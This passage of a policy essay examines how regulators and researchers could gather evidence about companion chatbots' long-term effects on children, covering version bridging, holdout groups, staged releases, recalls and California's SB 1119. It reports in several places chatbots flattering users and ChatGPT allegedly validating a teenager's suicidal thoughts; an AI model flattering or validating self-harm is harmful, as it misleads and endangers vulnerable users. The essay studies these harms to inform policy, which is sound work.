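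Evidence about a mechanism can therefore outlast evidence about a product. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery from GPT-4o left people less satisfied with their real social lives. GPT-4o has gone from ChatGPT, but people's weakness for flattery hasn't. If several trials had measured such an effect, researchers could make a rough prediction for a new version:

change in outcome ≈ effect per unit of behaviour × change in behaviour.

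Suppose every 10 additional flattering replies per 100 lower social satisfaction by 0.04 standard deviations. A new version that flatters in 35 of every 100 replies instead of 60 should raise satisfaction by 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.10 standard deviations.

The prediction assumes a linear relationship, but the real one may be curved. When Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with users, attachment peaked at a middle setting and then fell. Predictions are most reliable within the range that researchers have tested. The new version may also differ in other ways, such as by flattering less but remembering more. Evidence about how a feature causes harm can count against a version that has it, but can't show that a version without it is safe.

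The French trial avoids the problem in a different way. People chose their own tools, so the result describes the mix of chatbots that French adults used in early 2026 and doesn't depend on any single version. But this also means that every company can say the harm came from another company's chatbot.

### A bridge from the old trial to the new version

Makers of biological medicines, such as antibodies grown in living cells, have a similar problem whenever they change their manufacturing process. The company first compares the old and new products in the laboratory, and regulators require new data from patients only if that comparison leaves doubts. Medical researchers also run "bridging studies", which are smaller studies that extend existing trial results to a new situation, such as another country's patients.

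A similar procedure for chatbots could have five steps:

1. Run a proper trial of one version, the anchor, and record its replies in a fixed set of test conversations.
2. Choose a few behaviours that probably affect the outcome, such as flattery, invitations to keep talking and referrals to other people.
3. Set a limit for each behaviour in advance. For example, the share of flattering replies may not move more than five percentage points from the anchor's.
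4. After every change, test the whole product, including its memory and system prompt, in the same conversations with the same judge.
5. If every behaviour stays within its limit, go on relying on the old trial. If one moves beyond it, collect new data from people, starting with a short trial.

Each new version has to be compared with the anchor, because comparing it only with the previous version would let small changes add up, as they could with a non-inferiority margin. If the anchor flatters in 20 percent of replies and each update adds three percentage points, the second update reaches 26 percent and triggers a new trial. The test also needs enough conversations, because with 1,000 per version and flattery at around 20 percent, chance alone can move the measured difference by about 3.5 points either way.

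The limits should apply to improvements as well. On OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 scored 50 percent and the October version 97 percent. The replies improved on this test, but a trial of the August version would no longer describe the product, and better replies might keep a child talking for longer. A company shouldn't have to delay an urgent safety fix until a new trial is finished, but it should stop citing the old trial once the fix is released.

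This procedure fails if the list omits behaviours that matter, and nobody has yet shown which benchmark scores predict long-term wellbeing. The tests also change between versions. OpenAI adopted harder tests because newer models were scoring close to the maximum on the old ones, and it warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. With the October update, OpenAI introduced new tests and ran them on both the old and new versions, which is the right solution but works only while someone can still run the old version.

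### Three ways to keep comparing

Companies could also build comparisons with people into each release. The simplest way is to keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version. Everyone else gets the new one, and the company surveys both groups about loneliness after three, six and 12 months. Because the updated group is so large, almost all of the chance variation comes from the small group, which needs about

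7.85 / d²

people, half as many as each group in an ordinary trial. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 3,140 completed surveys. If one person in ten answers, the company has to hold back about 31,400 users.

Researchers comparing an old version of a system with its successor have to choose at random which users stay on the old one. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day, but comparing them with everyone else would have been useless for this purpose, because they had stayed out of preference and some may have been unusually attached to it.

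Keeping some users on an old version for comparison becomes indefensible if that version has a dangerous fault. Few people would want to leave suicidal users with the August version of GPT-5, for example. If the company updates its product four times in a year, the comparison measures only the combined effect of all four updates. It also doesn't show whether users would be better off with no chatbot.

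In a staggered release, everyone eventually gets the new version. A company could divide its users at random into three groups, which get the new version in January, April and July, and survey all three just before each release. In the April survey, the first group has had the new version for three months and the others haven't had it. By the July survey, the first group has had it for six months, the second for three, and the third still hasn't had it. After that, no group is left without it for comparison, so a harm that takes nine months to appear would go undetected. A release staggered over two weeks to avoid technical trouble would provide almost no evidence about loneliness. Sending the update to paying customers first would reintroduce confounding.

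A platform trial is more ambitious. It tests several treatments against a single comparison group, and treatments can join or leave while the trial continues. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid treatments this way, dropping some and adding others. For chatbots, an independent team would keep recruiting participants and randomly assign each to one of the current versions or to the comparison group, which might use no chatbot. The team would add new versions on release and drop any that proved harmful. Testing five versions would take six groups in a platform trial, compared with ten in separate trials.

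Each version needs comparison participants recruited at the same time. Researchers may be tempted to save on recruitment by comparing a version that joined the study in 2029 with people who entered the comparison group in 2027. But if loneliness had fallen by one point across the country in between, the new version would look one point better than it is.

The hardest problem is that companies can retire a version before a long study of it ends. GPT-5 stayed in ChatGPT for about six months, so participants assigned to use it for a year would have lost it halfway through. OpenAI continued to offer the retired models to developers, so a research team could have built its own app with one. But the team would have been testing an old model without ChatGPT's memory, safeguards and design.

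To study long-term outcomes, it may be better to assign people to a company's chatbot, with any updates the company makes during the year. The result would measure how well the company looked after its users across several versions. This approach also fits Article 10 of the Chinese Measures, which requires the provider to have the safety capabilities.

### What the law counts as a new product

China requires a new safety assessment after a significant technical change, and when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The size triggers make sense even for a product that hasn't changed, because a harm that affects one user in 100,000 would probably go unnoticed among the first 10,000 users but would affect about ten in a million. There are no higher thresholds, and a service as large as Doubao passed these long ago. Latham & Watkins note that providers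 are responsible for safety throughout a service's life, including during upgrades and closure.

California's SB 1119 requires a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or "substantially modified" chatbot, so much depends on how regulators and courts interpret that phrase. The October update to GPT-5 kept the model's name, but a rise from 27 to 92 percent seems substantial. Regulators could treat a chatbot as substantially modified when its behaviour moves outside the bridging limits, whatever the company calls the update.

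A strict trigger can discourage improvements, because a company that knows every safety fix will require a new assessment has a reason to postpone the fix or split it into pieces too small to require one. Regulators could let companies release urgent fixes immediately and submit the assessment a few weeks later. California's law will cause many modifications in July 2027, when operators switch off memory for children, and evidence about the chatbots that children used before then will become less useful.

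### Counting users in crisis

After a version is released, incident reports from users, parents and clinicians are most useful if they record the date, the version and whether memory was on, because engineers may not be able to reproduce the failure without those details. Lawsuits can also bring cases to light. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding.

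The number of reports is a poor measure of how often harm occurs, because it also depends on publicity and on who is looking. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. If OpenAI doubled that team, it would probably find more incidents even if ChatGPT had become safer.

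Companies can also estimate how many of their users show signs of trouble. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society puts the first two figures at 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

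The February 2026 update included a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new estimates of this kind. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), an article about a different report.

Some of these 1.2 million people would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and a count with no comparison group can't show how many. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made suicidal or how many it has helped.

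Changes in the figure are also hard to interpret, because both the count and the share can rise without any change in anyone's risk. If the share stayed at 0.15 percent while the number of users grew from 800 to 900 million, the count would rise from 1.2 to 1.35 million. The share can rise when the mix of users changes. Suppose 0.10 percent of adults and 0.40 percent of teenagers show signs of crisis. If teenagers go from 10 to 20 percent of users, the overall share rises from 0.13 to 0.16 percent, and a newspaper could report a 23 percent increase in suicidal users after the latest update.

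Keeping a random group of users on the old version would make these counts far more informative. One percent of 900 million users is nine million people, and at OpenAI's rate about 13,500 of them would show signs of suicidal planning in a week. With that many cases, the company could detect a difference of about 2.5 percent between the old and new versions, which no academic trial could do. It would still have to check that the new version hadn't merely changed what people were willing to write.

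### When the update does the harm

A new version of a chatbot can feel like a loss to someone attached to the old one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes users revolting over GPT-4o's retirement, partly because they found its successor cold. OpenAI had already brought GPT-4o back once after complaints, and says this feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Attached users therefore influence how warm the next version is for everyone, including children who never used the old one.

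Do and colleagues collected 30 disruptions to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven withdrew a service, character or model. Seven limited how much people could chat or how much of their chat history the service kept, five restricted what they could talk about, and four changed the underlying model. The other three removed a feature or a way of reaching the service. Half of the 30 had safety or legal reasons. In 20 cases, the company hadn't properly told users beforehand what would change and when, and in 22 it offered no practical help such as a way to export conversations.

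For 19 of these events, the team analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from users' forums, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. Programs classified the language of each post, and the team used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to account for outside events that affected everyone. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 percent. The odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5 percent, with an interval from a 1 percent fall to a 25 percent rise.

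Loneliness rose more where companies offered no practical help, and suicidal language rose more where users lost something they relied on for the relationship. Stress seemed to fade fast enough that the initial increase would be gone in about 15 days, although that estimate is also uncertain.

These figures probably overstate the typical harm. Except for complete losses of access, the team included only changes that had provoked documented complaints. The figures also count posts rather than users, so if upset users wrote more after an update and others did not, the share of distressed posts would rise even if no more users were distressed than before. A program may also misclassify grieving users' posts about death as suicidal. Even so, a possible rise in suicidal users is serious enough that companies should plan for it.

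Some precautions are easy to take. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, especially among people who were more attached. The Chinese Measures require advance notice when a provider ends a whole service, but it is less clear whether that covers Doubao and Qwen, which closed their personas but kept running. Companies can also let users export their conversations, or keep the old version available for a while if it isn't dangerous.

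Distress about a change also complicates comparisons between versions. In the first weeks after an update, users who received it have lost a familiar companion, while those still on the old version haven't, so a safer version could look worse. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning new users to the old or new version, since they have no companion to lose. But results from new users can't show how the change would affect someone like Nora, who has confided in the old version for a year.

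## Who should produce the evidence, and how much should be required before release?

Every study of a chatbot's long-term effects requires people who use it for a long time. If a regulator bars children from a chatbot until long-term data exist, nobody can collect those data from children. Letting children use it earlier puts them at risk while researchers study whether it harms them.

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one child in 100, and a study takes a year to show it. If a million children start using it at launch, it will have harmed 10,000 of them by the time the results arrive. If only 5,000 are allowed to use it during the study, it will have harmed 50. But if the chatbot helps one child in 100 instead, 9,950 children miss out on that help because of the limit.

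### Proof first or safeguards first

Supporters of AB 1064, a vetoed California bill, thought the company should bear the burden of this uncertainty. The company chooses the launch date, earns the money and holds the data. A child can't repeat her adolescence if the product turns out to be harmful. A company that may sell without proof also has little reason to pay for a study that could embarrass it.

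The Assembly committee's analysis of the bill describes one of the terrible cases behind it, the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine in April 2025, after months in which ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. In *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, Raine's parents say companies released these chatbots to children "with vastly inadequate protections". Such cases are a strong argument for requiring proof about failures that testers can find before launch, but a weaker one for requiring proof about loneliness at 18, which no test before launch can supply.

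Governor Newsom called the interactions that the bill targeted "abhorrent" but vetoed it because it could have unintentionally banned these products for minors altogether. His concern was reasonable, since no company could have met the bill's standard if courts had read it literally. He promised to build on SB 243, the narrower law he had signed.

Industry groups also objected to the successor bill, SB 1119. TechNet, a trade association, argued that legislators had no empirical record of whether SB 243 was working. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child" nearly impossible to interpret, because children differ so much in development and resilience. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that yearly risk assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small companies.

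*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes the best case against a broad duty to prevent harm. A company that fears lawsuits over a vague duty may block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, including when a child has nobody else to ask. ITIF prefers parental controls, crisis referrals, industry standards and public money for research.

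TechNet is right that there is little evidence, but that is partly because no law required companies to produce it. Parental controls don't supply the missing evidence. A parent deciding whether to allow an hour of use a night needs to know how that much use affects a child, and a publicly funded study can't find out quickly without the company's cooperation.

ITIF also praises a Utah law that requires testing to ensure a mental health chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Researchers could test this as a non-inferiority claim by comparing the chatbot with human therapists. But the law covers only mental health chatbots, and for many lonely children the realistic alternative to a companion chatbot is spending the evening alone rather than seeing a therapist.

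### Recall

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) argues that regulators should treat companion chatbots as a public health problem. New products would need approval before launch. For products already on sale, the urgent tool would be recall, which takes an unsafe product off the market until its maker redesigns it. Bernstein argues that most proposed "bans" on companions for children are really recalls, because a company could return with a safer design.

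The most persuasive argument is about competition. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering loses users to companies that don't, which discourages any of them from acting alone. A rule that binds them all removes that disadvantage. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, and Bernstein thinks the power to require recalls would, just by existing, make companies test more carefully. Attorneys general from 42 states and territories have also urged AI companies to adopt recall procedures, and to let outsiders evaluate models before release and publish the results without the company's approval.

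A recall creates the same dilemma if the company must prove long-term safety before its chatbot can return to the market, because it needs users to gather that evidence. A recall can also hurt the users it is meant to protect. Some users of companion apps became distressed when a company suddenly withdrew a character. A regulator could reduce both problems by withdrawing a product from users in stages, with notice and in a random order, which would show how children fare with and without it.

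### Minimum viable evidence

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) reject the usual sequence, in which scientists first prove a harm and only then test remedies. According to the University of Cambridge, where Amy Orben works, they describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack data and money. Good causal evidence then comes too late, and governments can't regulate without it, so companies have even less reason to fund research.

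Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold for starting to test an intervention. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts in a rapid "science court" would set the threshold. Researchers would then test safer designs while others were still investigating the harm. Orben and Matias also want public registries where people can report harms, much as they report polluted waterways. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* argues that people facing digital harms aren't against science but can't wait for it.

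The proposal doesn't include a formula, but a simple one shows why the threshold should depend on the intervention. Let p be the probability that a feature is harmful, H the benefit of restricting it if it is, and C the cost of restricting it if it isn't. Restricting the feature is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + H).

Suppose H is 9. If memory is harmless, the loss from switching off a chatbot's long-term memory for half its young users for three months would be small, say 1, so a 10 percent suspicion of harm is enough to justify it. The loss from a permanent ban on companions for everyone under 18 might be 6, which raises the threshold to 40 percent. The threshold for making a company pay for the damage should be higher still. *Creating accountability for public health impacts of commercial products and services* calls for consensus that there is reasonable certainty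 about the cause.

The proposal would lower the threshold for a company that obstructs or fails to support independent research and isn't open about its own safety tests. Otherwise, companies could face fewer rules by hiding more information.

Silence can also be evidence in itself. Suppose 20 percent of features are harmful, and that companies with internal results keep quiet about 70 percent of the harmful features but only 20 percent of the harmless ones. The probability that a feature is harmful, given that the company has kept quiet about it, is then

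(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.47.

Lowering the threshold because a company is silent makes sense only if the company has results to hide. A startup with no research staff is silent because it has no results, so a regulator should lower the threshold when a company refuses access, not because it is small.

### Would low thresholds produce bad rules?

Experts often disagree about the same evidence. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, note that scientific organisations examining social media and adolescent mental health reached different conclusions and recommended different policies. Experts also disagreed over Britain's planned social media ban for under-16s. In January 2026, DSIT's scientific consortium said its ability to judge whether time on social media affects young people's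 mental health was "poor". When the ban was about to become policy, a media lecturer told the Science Media Centre that the global evidence supported it. How much evidence a panel requires will therefore depend partly on who its members are.

A low threshold will flag some harmless features. Suppose regulators suspect 100 features, of which 20 are harmful, and weak evidence flags 18 of the harmful ones and 24 of the harmless ones. If every flag becomes a permanent rule, 24 of the 42 rules are mistakes. If every flag instead leads to a trial that confirms 80 percent of real harms and wrongly finds harm in 5 percent of harmless features, regulators end up with about 14 correct rules and one mistaken one.

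Minimum viable evidence is therefore a defensible reason to run an experiment but a much weaker reason to pass a law. A temporary restriction can easily become permanent, because politicians don't want to be responsible for exposing children to a suspected danger again. A restriction adopted on weak evidence should expire on a fixed date unless a trial supports it. Researchers also have to watch for harm from the restriction itself. For example, a chatbot without memory might have no record that a child mentioned suicide the day before, which is presumably why SB 1119 doesn't count information needed for a child's safety as memory.

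### How medicines reach children

Medicines regulators face the same dilemma and let the number of users grow with the evidence. Developers usually test a new drug on 20 to 100 volunteers, then on up to several hundred patients, and then on 300 to 3,000. Even so, regulators approve drugs with little long-term data. For drugs intended for long-term use, the international guideline ICH E1 suggests studying about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 people has a serious reaction, the yearly risk could still be as high as about 3 percent, by the rule of three.

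Regulators can accept this because companies still have duties after approval. They must report adverse reactions, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order further studies or withdraw a drug. The FDA sometimes grants "accelerated approval" based on a promising proxy, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. Some companies were slow to do so, and since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that the confirming trial be under way before it approves the drug. A chatbot regulator should likewise require the confirming study to be under way before release, because companies tend to lose interest in long studies once their product is on sale.

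Drug companies usually test new drugs in adults before testing them in children. American law requires paediatric studies of many new drugs but lets the FDA defer them until there is enough evidence from adults. If a disease and its response to treatment are similar in adults and children, the FDA can infer the benefit from adult trials and require only dose and safety data from children. This inference is much less useful for companion chatbots. Adults have already learned how to make friends, so an adult trial can't show whether a chatbot stops a 13-year-old from learning how.

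The FDA already has authority over chatbots intended to treat an illness. When its advisers discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, it had not authorised any. Bernstein points out that software regulation depends on the maker's intent, so a companion sold as a friend escapes the scrutiny that a chatbot sold as a therapist receives. Woebot, one of the few chatbots with early trial evidence, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Perversely, people could still confide in general-purpose chatbots that had never applied for FDA authorisation. Bernstein would regulate products by their impact instead.

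The analogy with medicines fails in other ways:

- A drug has a disease to treat, and the benefit can justify a known risk. A companion for healthy children promises no comparable benefit, which is a reason to tolerate less harm.
- Patients generally can't get a drug before approval, but roughly half of American teenagers already report using companion chatbots, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A strict rule for new products could leave them with older, worse ones.
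- A doctor sets the dose of a drug, and the molecule stays the same. A child decides how long to talk, and the company can change the chatbot overnight.
- A chatbot produces text, so American companies may challenge an approval scheme as a restriction on free speech. A Florida judge rejected that defence in a lawsuit against Character.AI, but the case settled, and no higher court has decided the question.

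A bill in the North Carolina General Assembly would require chatbots to be licensed, much as drugs are approved, but would not require clinical trials. Licensees would have to meet minimum benchmarks, undergo a third-party audit every year and file quarterly performance reports that include incidents. This would be easier to run than drug approval, but it would have all the weaknesses of benchmarks as evidence about children's lives.

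### The companies already run the experiments

Technology companies constantly test new versions of their products on random groups of users, which is the design researchers want. They rarely publish the effects on users' wellbeing, and publishing has sometimes hurt them. In 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that Facebook had altered the emotional content of 689,003 people's news feeds for a week. The effects were tiny, but the study caused an outcry because nobody had asked the users for consent. Companies could respond to this kind of criticism by asking for consent or by not publishing their results.

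In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to study people who deactivated Facebook, according to court filings in a lawsuit by American school districts, which Reuters reported on in November 2025. People who stayed away for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings say Meta ended the project without publishing the result. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped because the study's method was flawed, and that it had worked for years to make its products safer.

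Meta's objection is plausible. People who know they have left Facebook may report feeling better because they expect to. But Allcott and colleagues published deactivation experiments that had the same weakness and also found small improvements, so the Mercury result would have been consistent with the public evidence, though not conclusive. The relevant issue for chatbots is who decided that the flaw was fatal, and when. A company that can judge a method after seeing the results will find more flaws when the results are unwelcome.

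Other internal documents are less informative. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, written by campaigners on the issue, cites Meta research in which large majorities of clinicians believed that social media worsens adolescents' anxiety and depression. That shows what Meta knew about clinicians' opinions, but not whether the clinicians were right.

Companies should have a role in research, since only they can randomise versions for millions of users, but they should not control the studies they pay for. Drug companies fund most trials of their own drugs, but they register them in advance and give the FDA data on individual patients, which its staff can reanalyse. A chatbot company could pay for a trial while an independent team assigned the versions, held the data and published the result whatever it was. Tech Policy Press' *Bridging the gap between litigation and science* describes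 a proposal by Matias and Penney for courts to use settlements to create funds for independent research. That money would arrive only after something had gone badly wrong, so a yearly fee based on the number of young users would be more dependable.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

DSIT's scientists suggested that the British government explore making companies collect and share outcomes such as mood or wellbeing when they test their products, particularly on children. This would take little extra work, because the tests already have random groups and only need a questionnaire. The scientists had aggregate data in mind, which protects privacy. Companies should then report the share of children who got clearly worse as well as the average.

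SB 1119 offers outsiders much less. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, a chatbot that allows child users needs an independent audit by 1 January 2029 or before its first public release, whichever is later, and another every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, including those behind many specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

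The auditors examine policies, internal controls and the operator's tests of its safeguards. They don't have to measure any child's wellbeing. The statute has two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on the outcome of another bill, AB 1405. One version has conflict-of-interest rules that allow the operator to pay the auditor but prohibit making the payment depend on the result.

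The public gets a high-level summary. The attorney general gets a longer one and can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. A June draft would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymised, aggregated audit data, but the enacted text does not. According to CalMatters' record of the bill's versions, the legislature also dropped a yearly public report on the audits.

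Another clause could make research harder. From July 2027, operators may use or share a child's personal information from a chatbot only to provide the service, protect safety and security, or meet legal obligations. This rightly stops companies from selling what children confide, but it has no explicit exception for research, so a company could cite it to refuse to share logs with a university. Families can still donate their own data, because SB 1119 preserves parents' existing right to request it.

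The European Union has gone further with social media. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, approved researchers can apply through a national regulator for internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must be studying systemic risks, which include risks to minors and to mental wellbeing. The rule fits companion chatbots badly because many have too few users, and a private conversation with a machine isn't much like a public platform. It also covers only data a company already has, so researchers can't use it to find out how lonely users were if nobody asked them.

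American regulators can demand information directly from companies. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. Regulators can use such an order to learn whether a company has looked for harm, which they would need to know before lowering an evidence threshold in response to obstruction.

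### Experiments with children

American rules for publicly funded research let children take part in a study of minimal risk if a parent gives permission and the child agrees. Riskier studies generally have to offer the child a prospect of direct benefit that justifies the risk, with a narrow exception for studies of the child's own condition whose risk is only slightly above minimal. A company's private product tests usually fall outside these rules. A company can therefore give a more flattering chatbot to a million children without the ethics board approval that a university would need to give a gentler one to 200.

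An ethical trial needs real uncertainty about which group will do better. That condition alone doesn't justify giving a companion to a healthy 13-year-old who has never wanted one, because she has little to gain. Three other designs are easier to defend:

1. Existing users get either the current version or one with more safeguards, so nobody gets anything riskier than they had.
2. Families who have already decided to allow a first chatbot agree that chance will decide whether the child starts now or in three months. This measures the effect of starting without persuading anyone to start.
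3. Current users take a break of a few weeks, with support. This withholds something that a child may rely on, so researchers should give notice, offer a human contact and let any child return to the chatbot.

Because SB 1119 will let parents change the default limits on time and memory, researchers could randomly choose which families receive advice to keep those limits.

A study that requires a parent's permission will miss many of the young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice without telling anyone, including those whose difficulties begin at home. Ethics boards can sometimes waive this requirement for low-risk research, and an anonymous survey is more likely to qualify than a trial.

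Transcripts need stricter protection than questionnaires because they can expose people who never agreed to take part, such as a friend whose eating disorder Nora writes about. Researchers can often avoid reading the text by running a classifier inside the company's systems and taking out only counts, such as how many replies discouraged a child from seeing friends. They should tell children at the start what would end confidentiality. From July 2027, California operators must respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by notifying a linked parent where that is safe or by connecting the child to a crisis line, so a trial there can't promise confidentiality that would rule out these steps.

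An independent board should also be able to stop the trial. If its members check the results five times and treat any difference at the usual 5 percent level as real, they have about a 14 percent chance of a false alarm. They should demand much stronger evidence of benefit at the early checks. They can accept more false alarms about harm, because stopping the trial of a harmless chatbot too early does much less damage than continuing the trial of a dangerous one. A child who reports suicidal thoughts needs to see a clinician the same day, whatever the average results.

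### Letting the evidence grow with the users

A regulator could combine these ideas by limiting how many children may use a product until the evidence for it improves. The figures below are illustrative, and the margins are in standard deviations of loneliness.

| Stage | Children allowed | Evidence needed to move on | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before children | None | The complete product handles plain dangers such as suicidal statements, and a four-week trial with adults finds no serious problem | The company, with outsiders repeating the tests |
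| 2. Limited release | 5,000 | A three-month trial among existing users of companions excludes a worsening of 0.10 compared with the chatbots they use now | An independent team, at the company's expense |
| 3. Wider release | 100,000 | A 12-month trial excludes a worsening of 0.05, with separate results for vulnerable children | An independent team, at the company's expense |
| 4. General release | No limit | Renewal every two years, based on random comparisons between versions, incident reports and continued follow-up | The company, auditors and researchers with access to the data |

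The limits are high enough for the trials. If the new chatbot makes no difference and 30 percent of the children drop out, the second stage needs roughly 4,500 children and the third about 18,000. The second stage shows only that a product is no worse than its rivals, so the third must also compare it with having no chatbot. That requires families who agree to delay getting a first chatbot. Few will wait a whole year, so this comparison will cover a shorter period than the rest of the trial.

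At each stage, the regulator needs more options than approval or rejection. *Needs-guided engineering for adolescent mental health* (2026) proposes a series of evidence gates for tools aimed at teenagers, with four possible decisions: proceed, refine the product or the measurement, replace a burdensome tool with simpler support, or pause. A chatbot that reduces loneliness but shortens children's sleep by an hour could stay limited to 5,000 users while the company fixed its behaviour at night.

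Products that already have millions of young users can't start at the first stage without a mass recall. Their makers could get two years to complete the third-stage trial among current users. If a company refused to cooperate, the regulator could apply the principle of Orben and Matias and switch off suspect features for children on weaker evidence. A small company could stay below 5,000 users or join a shared trial, so only companies whose products reach many children would have to pay for a large study.

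Testing will still miss some slow harms, because they may appear only after general release. Researchers should ask the first 5,000 families for permission to keep in touch until the children are adults, and the regulator should be able to send a product back to an earlier stage if those children do worse than the ones who waited.
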